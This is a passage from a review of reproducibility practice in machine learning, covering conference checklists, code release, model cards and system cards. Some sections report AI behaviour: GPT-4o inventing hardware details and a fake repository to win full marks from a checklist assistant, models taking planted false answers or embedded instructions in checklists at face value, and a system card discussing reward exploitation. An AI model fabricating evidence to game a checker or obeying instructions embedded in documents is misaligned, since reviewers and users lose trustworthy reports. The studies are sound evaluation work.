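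Coakley and colleagues also could not control for where authors chose to submit. Teams that dislike disclosure may prefer a conference with fewer demands, which would make a checklist look more effective than it is. Resubmission could bias the comparison the other way, because a team that adds hardware details for NeurIPS will probably leave them in when it sends a rejected paper to ICLR or AAAI. From 2019 onwards, the NeurIPS form may therefore have improved reporting at conferences that the study still treats as having no checklist. That would make reporting there improve faster before those conferences adopted their own checklists and hide any gain afterwards.

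These problems do not make the result evidence of a broad effect. Code sharing at NeurIPS grew by 5.04 points a year before the checklist and 4.91 points a year after it. Crediting the checklist with the spread of open code would require explaining why sharing grew just as fast before it was introduced.

### Hardware reporting at NeurIPS

Hardware was the only item whose slope rose at all five conferences. This is weak evidence on its own, because there is about a 20% chance that at least one of the seven items would rise at all five by luck. The size of the change at NeurIPS is much stronger evidence. A slope of 11.74 percentage points per year adds up to nearly 59 points between 2019 and 2024.

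Hardware reporting also sped up at ICLR, which did not ask for it, but only from 1.62 to 2.17 points a year. That increase might reflect a growing interest in computing costs among authors everywhere. The earlier trend lines for ICLR (to 2021) and ICML (to 2022) both include years when hardware reporting at NeurIPS was already climbing steeply, yet neither rises by more than 1.62 points a year. After ICML introduced its own checklist, which included a question about hardware, its rate rose to 7.35 points a year, though this is based on only two years of data. The timing makes it likely that the forms had an effect at NeurIPS, and perhaps at ICML. AAAI and IJCAI also asked about hardware and saw only small gains, so a question on a form is clearly not enough by itself.

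Some of the rise at NeurIPS may come from the completed checklists that it now publishes with the papers. If a paper and its checklist were in the same file, the language model could have counted the paper as reporting hardware that was named only in the checklist. Readers could still find the information, but the paper itself would not describe the experiment any better.

Reporting of software dependencies did not show the same increase. At NeurIPS, the share of papers giving a package and its version had been flat, then rose by 1.64 points a year, or about 8 points between 2019 and 2024. At AAAI, which also asked authors to report software, the share kept falling slightly. Some of the missing versions are surely in repositories the model did not open. Even so, when Coakley and colleagues read their 160 papers themselves, they found a package with its version in only 14.

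### Code sharing in 2025

The study by Coakley and colleagues ends in 2024, when code sharing was at its highest level. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found a decline in 2025. They covered ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, from 2021 to 2025. Their program extracted the web addresses from each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the authors' code. The program then tried to download the repository, and the model judged whether it contained training or testing code.

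Usable code is a stricter measure than a link in the text. By Hicsonmez and colleagues' published counts, about 49% of the papers accepted in 2024 at the three conferences that both studies cover had usable code for training or testing. Coakley and colleagues found a link in 69% of that year's empirical papers across their five conferences. The two groups of papers differ, but part of the gap must come from links that lead to nothing or to a nearly empty page.

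Training code matters most to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment from the start. The percentages below are shares of accepted papers, calculated from the published counts.

| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 37 | 43 | 43 | 39 |
| ICCV | 40 | 46 | not held | 35 |
| ICLR | 47 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| ICML | 30 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| NeurIPS | 37 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

The share of papers releasing training code fell at all five conferences in 2025, though by less than a percentage point at ICML. The share releasing either training or test code barely changed at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML, so Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts do not quite support their description of a marked decline at all five. More teams at ICLR and ICML seem to be releasing code that runs a finished model without the code that trained it.

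The two largest drops, at NeurIPS and ICCV, are harder to interpret because these conferences take place late in the year. Hicsonmez and colleagues gathered their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors who release code a few months after a conference would not have done so yet. At NeurIPS, the program also failed to download 2,067 repositories for 2025, compared with 858 for 2024, and some of those failures may come from the model picking the wrong link. The number of NeurIPS papers with training code rose slightly, from 1,903 to 1,927, while the number of accepted papers grew by almost a third.

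A later count of the same papers would show how much of the decline is real. If the decline holds up, the compulsory checklist at NeurIPS did not prevent it there, and authors may still answer "no" to the question about code. The prospect of more citations did not prevent it either, although papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it.

### What researchers say about their own practice

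A checklist might also change researchers' habits in ways that counting papers would not show. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, ran the same survey in 2022 and 2024. Each time they questioned 149 researchers, 125 in NLP and 24 in other areas of machine learning.

In 2024, 77% of respondents said they always or frequently released the code for their models, and 76% said the same of their data. Junior researchers reported sharing more, with 86% of doctoral students saying they always or frequently released code, compared with 71% of people who had held a doctorate for over 15 years. Although 97% of respondents thought work in their field should be easy to reproduce, only 9% were happy with how the field handled reproducibility.

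Behaviour had changed less than opinion. No single question about views or practice showed a statistically significant difference between the two years. Thomson and colleagues then had two outside annotators group the answers under three broader headings. Attempts to reproduce work and awareness of the issue had both increased significantly. Steps that make one's own work easier to reproduce had also increased, but not significantly. The share who said they *always* released their data fell by 6 percentage points, and the share who said they had raised reproducibility when reviewing papers fell by about 10.

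The survey had no questions about checklists, so its results cannot be linked to them. As Thomson and colleagues acknowledge, it also probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. This affects the percentages more than the comparison between years. The results on human evaluation, in which people judge a system's output, suggest how much survey answers can differ from published work. Of the respondents who had carried out human evaluations, 60% said they generally did one when they reported automatic scores, but a separate review of recent ACL papers found one in only 21 of the 115 that evaluated anything.

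## Who checks whether the checklist answers are true?

Every answer on a reproducibility checklist is the authors' own account of their work. ACL publishes the completed forms, and in the key to Ruan and Gurevych's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a tick means "the authors responded 'yes'". During review, usually only the reviewers can test these answers, and they have little time to do so using the paper and any supplementary files.

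Authors said they had supplied code for roughly 40% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions. Pineau and colleagues counted such a claim as confirmed if at least one reviewer also noted the code, and 71.5% of the claims met that standard. The other 28.5% may still have been true, because a reviewer who never opened the supplementary files could easily have missed the code. Confirmation shows only that a reviewer noticed some code. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission had code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it, and 1,315 times that it had helped them judge the paper.

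Reviewers made even less use of the checklist. Only 34% said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission. Those reviewers gave higher scores, but reviewers who already liked a paper may have been more inclined to find its checklist useful. Some answers are also hard to check quickly. For instance, when authors said error bars did not apply, a reviewer had to work out whether the experiments needed them. Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of authors' answers among the questions their programme left open.

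### A language model as checklist assistant

Five years later, NeurIPS hosted a trial of automated checking. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered it to authors before the 2024 submission deadline (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). Authors could choose whether to use it, and reviewers never saw the results.

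An author uploaded a paper with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions, the program sent GPT-4 the author's answer and justification, the NeurIPS guidance and the text of the paper with its appendices. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors saw green for a 1 and orange, meaning "needs improvement", for anything lower. The program did not process figures or follow links, so it could not check whether a code repository existed.

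The assistant received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. Every submission got an orange mark on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got 12 or 13. Marks this common would do little to help a reviewer pick out the false answers.

Authors were still fairly positive. Of the 63 who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. The share with a favourable view of its usefulness had been about 20 percentage points higher before they tried it. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccurate feedback and 14 said the assistant was too strict. It often flagged material as missing when the authors believed it was already in the paper. In one case it treated a study as involving human subjects because the paper discussed interpretability.

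Authors submitted a paper a second time in 40 cases. They changed at least one justification in 39 of these and at least one yes-or-no answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. However, Goldberg and colleagues compared only the checklists, not the papers, and had no control group, so the longer justifications do not show that the research was better documented. In the survey, 14 authors said they would expand their justifications, but only 6 planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Two said they would correct a wrong answer.

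Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could cheat. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds using the assistant's feedback, without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. For example, GPT-4o described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and made up a placeholder address for a code repository, and the assistant gave both answers full marks. Even a stronger model can't establish from a paper's text that a repository exists or that a run took place, though current models are much stronger than GPT-4.

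### How far readers agree on the answers

Checking an answer also requires agreement on what counts as a "yes". Three bachelor's theses from one student project at Delft University of Technology examined this in June 2026. Five student annotators completed the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 papers from the 2024 conference, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the same. The students first removed the authors' own checklists so the model could not copy them.

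Simeonova (2026), in *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, compared the model's answers with the annotators'. They matched 85% of the time on average. Simeonova also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the question about computing resources, for example, the model and the annotators agreed on 85% of papers, but chance would have produced about 62% agreement given how often each answered "yes" or "no", so kappa was 0.60. The average kappa was 0.58, excluding two questions where kappa is uninformative because nearly every answer was "yes".

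| NeurIPS question | Share of matching answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Information needed to reproduce the results | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 5. Data and code | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 6. Experimental settings | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 7. Statistical significance | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 8. Computing resources | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 12. Licences | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The model and the annotators disagreed partly because the model was given only the main PDF, while some teams put their hardware details or error bars in a separate supplementary file. They also disagreed on licences because the model required a named licence, while the annotators accepted a citation of the paper that introduced the dataset or model.

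The annotators did not always agree with each other either. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) found near-perfect agreement on experimental settings and on whether a paper discussed its limitations, but less agreement on statistical significance, broader impacts and the declaration of language-model use. The evidence is limited because only five papers had more than one annotator and the annotators were undergraduates. But if careful readers disagree about whether a paper's error bars are adequate, an author's "yes" may not be clearly true or false.

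*Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026) left the checklists in the papers and planted false answers in them. In ten papers the checklist claimed a code repository that did not exist, and in eight of them the model quoted the checklist as evidence. It did the same for half of the ten false claims about computing resources. An instruction in capital letters to ignore the authors' answers did not stop this. The model's final verdict was still correct in 24 of 30 cases, including ten truthful controls. Only removing the checklist forced the model to rely on the paper.

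Simeonova and Wielinga measured agreement between the model and people, and Opritoiu wrote the false answers deliberately. None of these results shows how often real authors answer incorrectly.

### Promised code that did not appear

Some answers are promises to release something later, so they can't be true or false yet. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a study of openness in NLP research, found that 36% of the papers promising to release data at LREC, a conference on language resources, gave no link to it. Some authors may have released the data later.

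Authors also make promises to reviewers during the discussion before a decision. Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used language models to extract these promises from ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024 and look for each one in the final paper. Authors averaged 11.8 promises per paper at ICLR and 4.1 at EMNLP. About 24% of the promises at ICLR and 27% at EMNLP were missing from the final version, most often extra experiments or comparisons.

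Unreleased code or data made up 4.76% of the broken promises at ICLR and 2.89% at EMNLP, or roughly 1% of all promises at each conference. These figures don't show how often authors kept their promises to release code, because Chen and Gurevych do not report how many such promises there were. The model also read the final paper and not the repository, so a link to an empty page could count as a promise kept. On a sample of 600 promises, the models' judgements matched human reference answers only 74% to 78% of the time. That error rate of 22% to 26% is close to the share of promises counted as broken, so the totals are rough estimates.

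Chen and Gurevych propose giving authors a list of the promises they made when they submit the final version, with room to explain why any no longer apply. They estimate that this would cost about three US cents per paper.

### Testing the answers by running the code

STAI-X, a much smaller conference, went further in 2026 and tested authors' statements before it published their papers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the audit, which covered 36 accepted papers with 133 tables and figures of results. For each result, authors listed the script, exact command, expected output and running time, and stated whether outsiders could reproduce all, part or none of it. An AI agent then inspected the code and tried to run it, taking at most 30 minutes per result. Human reviewers decided which problems to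 send to the authors.

They reported 20 problems in ten papers to the papers' authors. Fourteen involved missing code, and nine of those were in a single paper. Its authors acknowledged that several scripts listed as available were not in the submission, then supplied them and corrected the checklist. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 cases, but in six the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the result in full. For 68 of the 133 results, a full run needed more time or computing power than the audit allowed.

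Running the code also exposed errors that checking only whether it finished would have missed. The agent got new output for 48 results, but three of these still needed correction or explanation because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

Completed checklists did not always help the audit. Dong and colleagues repeated it on the ten papers with problems, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for action in 68 of 117 assessments with completed checklists, compared with 84 with blank ones. Many of the avoided requests were presumably unnecessary, since the authors had already explained the limitation. But one paper's completed checklist included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and the agent followed it in all three runs. In one of the runs with a blank checklist, the agent instead examined the code that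 had generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

### Intention and execution

In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) argue that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Authors who invented their results can answer "yes" to every question. An assistant like the one at NeurIPS can check that a paper reports error bars, but not that they come from real runs. Keita and Homan therefore want conferences to require a signed record of each run, produced by a service that authors do not control.

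They also concede that the checklist reminds authors to think about reproducibility and helps honest researchers avoid mistakes, which is the main point in its favour. How much this matters depends on how common deliberate fraud is. Keita and Homan cite a meta-analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists, across many fields, admitted to fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once. The true figure is probably higher because people underreport their own misconduct, but accidental omissions, such as forgetting to mention a GPU, are surely more common than invented results.

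Hardware reporting at NeurIPS rose steeply after 2019 without a systematic audit of checklist answers, which supports the case for a simple reminder. A reminder works best when authors can see what is missing by rereading their paper. It works less well when they wrongly believe that the right files are in the repository, which may be what happened with the missing scripts at STAI-X. Somebody has to open the repository to find that kind of mistake, even when everyone is honest.

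### Reproduction after publication

Apart from the committees that examine artifacts for badges, volunteers do the most organised checking. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began with ICLR 2018. Submissions were public during review, and students on graduate courses could reproduce one as their final project. Participants signed up for 123 papers that year and 90 the next.

The 2019 NeurIPS edition covered 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and its participants came from 73 institutions. The challenge opened on 31 October, just after the deadline for final papers, so that participants could use any released code and contact the authors. This was too late for their findings to affect which papers NeurIPS accepted. Reviewers assessed 84 of the reports and chose a small number for the journal *ReScience*. Most reports described in detail which parts of a paper the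 participants could reproduce and how closely, so Pineau and colleagues did not reduce them to a score.

Researchers can also use these reports to test whether reading a paper is enough to predict the result of trying to reproduce it. Opritoiu asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome for 40 papers from the challenge, and it was right about 14. Participants had partly reproduced 23 of the papers, and the model predicted complete success for 21 of those. It was worst at rating the risk of problems with the code and its environment, matching the participants' experience for only 7 papers.

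In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track on an experimental basis. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* first. The challenge's committee then checks mainly that it fits the track. Studies may examine papers published since 2025 at any leading machine learning conference or journal, and confirmations are as welcome as failures to reproduce a result. Authors present their papers at the conference in Sydney in December, but the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Volunteers get more recognition this way, but they still choose which papers to examine, so most published papers will probably never be checked like this.

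Coding agents could change that. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv organised an attempt to reproduce the main claims of every ICML 2026 paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs agents to identify a paper's claims, try to reproduce them and log the work as they go. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

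Verifying one claim is a weak test, since the organisers had extracted about 16 per paper. The participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. For 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results, so the reproductions need checking too. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers found that a paper was wrong, then withdrew the finding because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

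## What do model cards record, and how fully are they filled in?

People who download a trained model may never see a paper about it, and some models have no paper. They usually find a model card alongside the model's files. Researchers from Google and the University of Toronto proposed these cards in October 2018 and presented them at a conference on fairness and accountability the following January.

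*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) is concerned less with reproducibility than with models that work badly for some of the people they affect. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later research showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. These faults came to light only after companies had deployed the systems. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such faults earlier and publish what they found.

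"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggested a document of one or two pages with nine sections, and included two examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | The developers, date and version; a neural network first trained to recognise faces and then adapted to smiles |
| Intended use | Light uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs; not for judging emotions |
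| Factors | Age and gender; possible further factors include skin type, camera, lighting and humidity |
| Metrics | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test part of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrities' faces |
| Training data | The training part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Each error rate by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | The pictures show public figures |
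| Caveats and recommendations | The results do not cover race or skin type |

The breakdown by group is central to the proposal. An overall error rate can be low even when the model does badly on a small group, and checking one characteristic at a time can still miss the problem. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination against Black women. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men. The smile detector's predictions of "smiling" were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group.

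The second example covers two versions of a model that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card written for the first version would have misled users of the fifth, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

The intended readers of model cards include companies choosing a model, programmers building products on it, policymakers, and people affected by its decisions. Some are more technical, such as developers who compare results before training their own model or who are considering fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a new task), but even they do not need to repeat the original training.

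The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has no section on the computer or its software, and it uses "environment" to mean physical conditions such as lighting and humidity. Developers should describe the training algorithm and its parameters but need not reveal proprietary techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that details of the training data may be impossible to provide. They ask for more about evaluation, including the dataset, the preprocessing and how developers measured variation, for instance over five runs. Those details would help someone design a similar test, but not rerun the original one.

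To describe the data, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a companion document, such as the datasheet for datasets that Timnit Gebru and others had proposed. It explains how a dataset was built and what it is for. A datasheet and a model card together still leave gaps. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, points out that datasheets don't fully describe the conditions under which a model was tested, and that the original guidance for model cards predates today's general-purpose models.

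### The Hugging Face template

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, where the model card became the standard form of documentation. Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell wrote the updated template there and released it in 2022 with Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*. A card on the site is the README file in a model's repository. It starts with a header in a fixed format for computers, followed by text for people to read.

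Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its course for developers, says that model cards are not required and that authors may leave out sections. Since no part of the template is compulsory, the label "optional" on some parts marks only what the company considers less important.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* keeps Mitchell and colleagues' emphasis on uses, risks and evaluation, and recommends breaking results down by group. It adds sections on training, environmental impact and technical specifications, and a code sample for getting started. It calls for three kinds of contributor: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or sociologist who can judge a model's social effects.

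The training section is supposed to help readers "describe and replicate training", but the guidance calls for much less information than they would need. Developers should write one or two sentences about the training data, ideally with a link to a fuller description. An optional part on the training procedure covers preprocessing, speed, start and end times, and the size of the saved model. *Building a model card* is more useful for replication because it also recommends giving the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once) and the learning rate.

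Information about the runtime environment is spread over several places:

| Place | Field | What developers should enter | Labelled optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | Hardware | Minimum processing power, storage and memory | Yes |
| Technical specifications | Software | No guidance | Yes |
| Environmental impact | Hardware type, hours used, cloud provider, region | What they used, for estimating carbon emissions | No |
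| Header | Library name | The library that loads the model, without a version | Recommended for most libraries |
| Header | Hardware used, under carbon emissions | For example, eight A100 GPUs | "If possible" |

A user can tell from the minimum hardware whether the model will run on their machine, but not which machine the developers used to train or test it. The template asks for that hardware only under environmental impact, because emissions depend on it. A developer can fill in the software field with just "PyTorch", the name of a popular machine learning library.

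The header mainly helps people find and load models. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it can list the language, licence, training datasets, task and base model (the model the developers started from). Visitors can filter the site by these entries, and the site uses the library name to choose which loading code to offer. None of the fields described in *Model Cards* records a library's version.

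The part of the header for test results covers versions in slightly more detail. ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards*, a copy of the specification on another site, includes an optional field for the exact revision of the test dataset. A newer format, described in the Hugging Face documentation, requires only the benchmark, the task and the score. Developers can add a note on the set-up, such as whether the model had access to tools. Results can also receive a "verified" mark if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with approved software.

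Hugging Face's practical advice likewise concentrates on getting a model to run. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends listing training parameters and hardware needs, and testing every code sample in a clean environment after release. Such a test could reveal a missing package before users run into it.

Some training programs write a card automatically, and these cards can record the software in more detail than the template calls for. The card for *model_save* on Hugging Face, for example, lists the random seed, learning rate, batch size, optimizer and number of epochs. It also lists the exact versions of three libraries, including a PyTorch build for CUDA 12.1, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. But the base model's name is blank, the dataset is "unknown", and the description and intended uses sections contain only a note that more information is needed.

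Nobody could repeat that training without the data, and the card also omits the GPU, its driver and the operating system. Still, the example shows that information is easy to collect when the program already has it. The program could copy the library versions without any effort from the developer, but the model's purpose is missing because a person had to write it.

### How complete are the cards?

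Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A program then searched each card for keywords that indicated particular sections. For instance, if a card mentioned CO2, the program counted it as having a section on environmental impact.

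| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote about training far more often than about the limitations and test results that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted users to see. The share of cards with a training section was also rising, while the shares with sections on limitations and evaluation were falling.

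Training sections often lack details needed to repeat the training. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found hyperparameters in 39.5% of the sections, or about 29% of all cards. Training data appeared in 32.7% of the sections and the steps of the training procedure in 25.1%. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score for a whole test set, without a breakdown by group.

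Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of about two million models on Hugging Face had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. Some of the growth may come from software that creates cards during training or uploading, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more developers are writing cards.

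Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, used data from June 2024 and excluded models that were not ready for use. Of the remaining 456,545 models, 15.9% documented evaluation and 2.2% documented risks. Liang and colleagues' 2022 figure for evaluation was 15.4%, but only of models that had a card. As a share of all repositories, their figures would be about 6.6% for evaluation and 7.5% for limitations. Reporting of evaluations may therefore have become more common and reporting of risks less common. This comparison is tentative because the two studies selected models differently and may have defined risk differently.

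More recent figures for training information are no better than those from 2022. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to measure how much of a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, could be filled in from the model's page. The tool was run on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found training datasets for 39% of them and hyperparameters for about 25%. On average, the models scored 19.5% on the fields that correspond to a model card. The tool may have missed details that developers gave in ordinary prose, which would make these rates too low.

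Inconsistent section names make it harder to measure how fully model cards are filled in. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) collected documentation for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A program that looks for a few fixed terms will miss some of these sections, and a person comparing two models has to search each card from the beginning.

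More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. These rates are so far above those Chakraborti and colleagues found that the 100 models must be much better documented than most models on the site. As in their study, though, technical descriptions were more common than accounts of what can go wrong.

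Mamirov and colleagues also designed a detailed 100-point scoring system for documentation, but it gives little weight to the runtime environment. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points, and serious risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks for another 20. The hardware used for training and running the model counts for 2 points, software frameworks for 2 and dependencies for 1, so a developer could leave out all three and still score 95. These priorities may be sensible for judging a model's safety.

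In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. These are general-purpose models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card. An explicit licence was available for 85%, safety-specific fields for 75.2%, and an acceptable-use policy for 21.2%.

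Chae and colleagues measured safety content by counting keywords from a US government list of AI risks. This method cannot distinguish test results from standard warnings. They also criticize cards that warn of harmful output without explaining how anyone tested for it. They found that developers rarely disclose which other models supplied training examples or feedback. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to reconstruct the training, because another model's output may be a large part of the data.

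The number of keywords depended mostly on the company, with many in cards from Meta and Google and few in those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so the widely used models in the group were no more likely than the less popular ones to have thorough safety documentation. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand won't fix the problem, and they call for a standard safety card, along with use policies and licences written for open-weight models.

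### Do cards change what people do?

Even a complete model card may not affect anyone's decisions. Liang and colleagues tested this in November 2022 on 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison, they picked 92 similar models at random and left their documentation alone. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

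effect = change for models given cards − change for comparison models

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The effect was practically zero in the larger batch, but there was a clear increase in the smaller one. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is a weak explanation for the difference, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The smaller batch had only 16 models, so one or two that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the rise. It remains uncertain from this experiment whether cards increase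 downloads at all.

Downloads are also a poor measure of what Mitchell and colleagues hoped to achieve. A card that discloses a model's weaknesses, such as poor performance on a particular group, should lead some people who serve that group not to use it, so success would mean fewer downloads. Many downloads come from programs that fetch a model automatically, without anyone reading the card.

Popular models tend to have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models and compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other, but card lengths overlapped considerably. A randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 65% of the time. Popular models' cards also contained more code examples and more links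 to papers and code.

This correlation does not show that writing more attracts users. A large laboratory can produce both a better model and a better card, and developers may improve a card after the model becomes popular. Wu and colleagues collected the cards and download figures at the same time, so they could not tell which came first, and they do not interpret the result as causal.

Chae and colleagues saw no connection between downloads and documentation, but their result doesn't necessarily contradict this finding. They compared only models already among the 500 most popular, and they counted words about safety and governance. Wu and colleagues covered a much wider range of popularity and counted all the words. A long card can be full of installation instructions and say little about the model's risks.

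There is even less evidence about developers. In a sample of 7,902 projects, Chakraborti and colleagues found that those reporting an evaluation were also more likely to document risks, perhaps because careful teams do both. But among 789 language models on a public ranking, the higher-scoring ones were less likely to document their risks and limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competing for a high score draws developers' attention away from other kinds of testing.

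Automation has changed what cards contain. In the 2022 data, about 85% of the sections on environmental impact had the standard wording of two tools that build models and write part of the card. Developers who used these tools disclosed emissions without having to decide to. Another tool, DocML, prompts developers to write the sections themselves as they work. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a laboratory trial of DocML, but the trial was too short to show whether developers keep up the habit. Neither result is evidence that a developer trained, tested or released a model differently because of the card.

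### System cards and the European form

Companies that sell access to AI systems often publish a longer document called a system card, which can cover the model, the safeguards around it and tests of the whole system. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation for five models from 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 concentrated on safety tests, including tests for biological and cybersecurity risks, and outside organisations ran some of the safety tests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 had sections on the risks of letting the model act on its own and on its tendency to exploit flaws in its training. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture and safety.

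These documents contain far more about a model's behaviour than the average Hugging Face card. They are not meant to let anyone retrain the model, which would take the code, the data and, for the largest models, enormous computing power. Repeating an evaluation is more realistic, but an outsider would need access to the same model version, the exact prompts, the settings and the scoring method. Mamirov and colleagues found many system cards too general to act on, and others incomplete or hard for outside auditors to understand.

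*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking a published score to information about the benchmark and to a log of the run, with its prompts, answers, scores and configuration. It compared earlier formats, including model cards, and found none that linked these elements. The log would let a reader see why two teams got different scores for the same model, even if the reader could not afford to repeat the test.

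The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give some of it to businesses that build on the model. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's design, training process, data sources, and the computation and energy used in training. The public does not normally see the completed form.

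The Act is more specific about software than the Hugging Face template, because it requires the versions of software relevant to using the model, where applicable. But the form does not require the training code, the dataset itself, random seeds or a full list of the packages installed during training, so even a regulator could not rerun the training from a completed form. It also does not require the prompts and scoring code needed to repeat an evaluation exactly.

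The strictest disclosure rules probably apply to few of the models on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues note that European requirements to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and California's to those above 10<sup>26</sup>. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, European lawmakers also largely exempted open-source AI from strict reporting standards. Developers of most downloadable models still decide what to put on the card.

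## What does an artifact badge certify, and do badges change behaviour?

Authors fill in their own checklists, and developers write their own model cards. Artifact badges require a check by someone else, although for the simplest badge this may involve little more than confirming that a link works.

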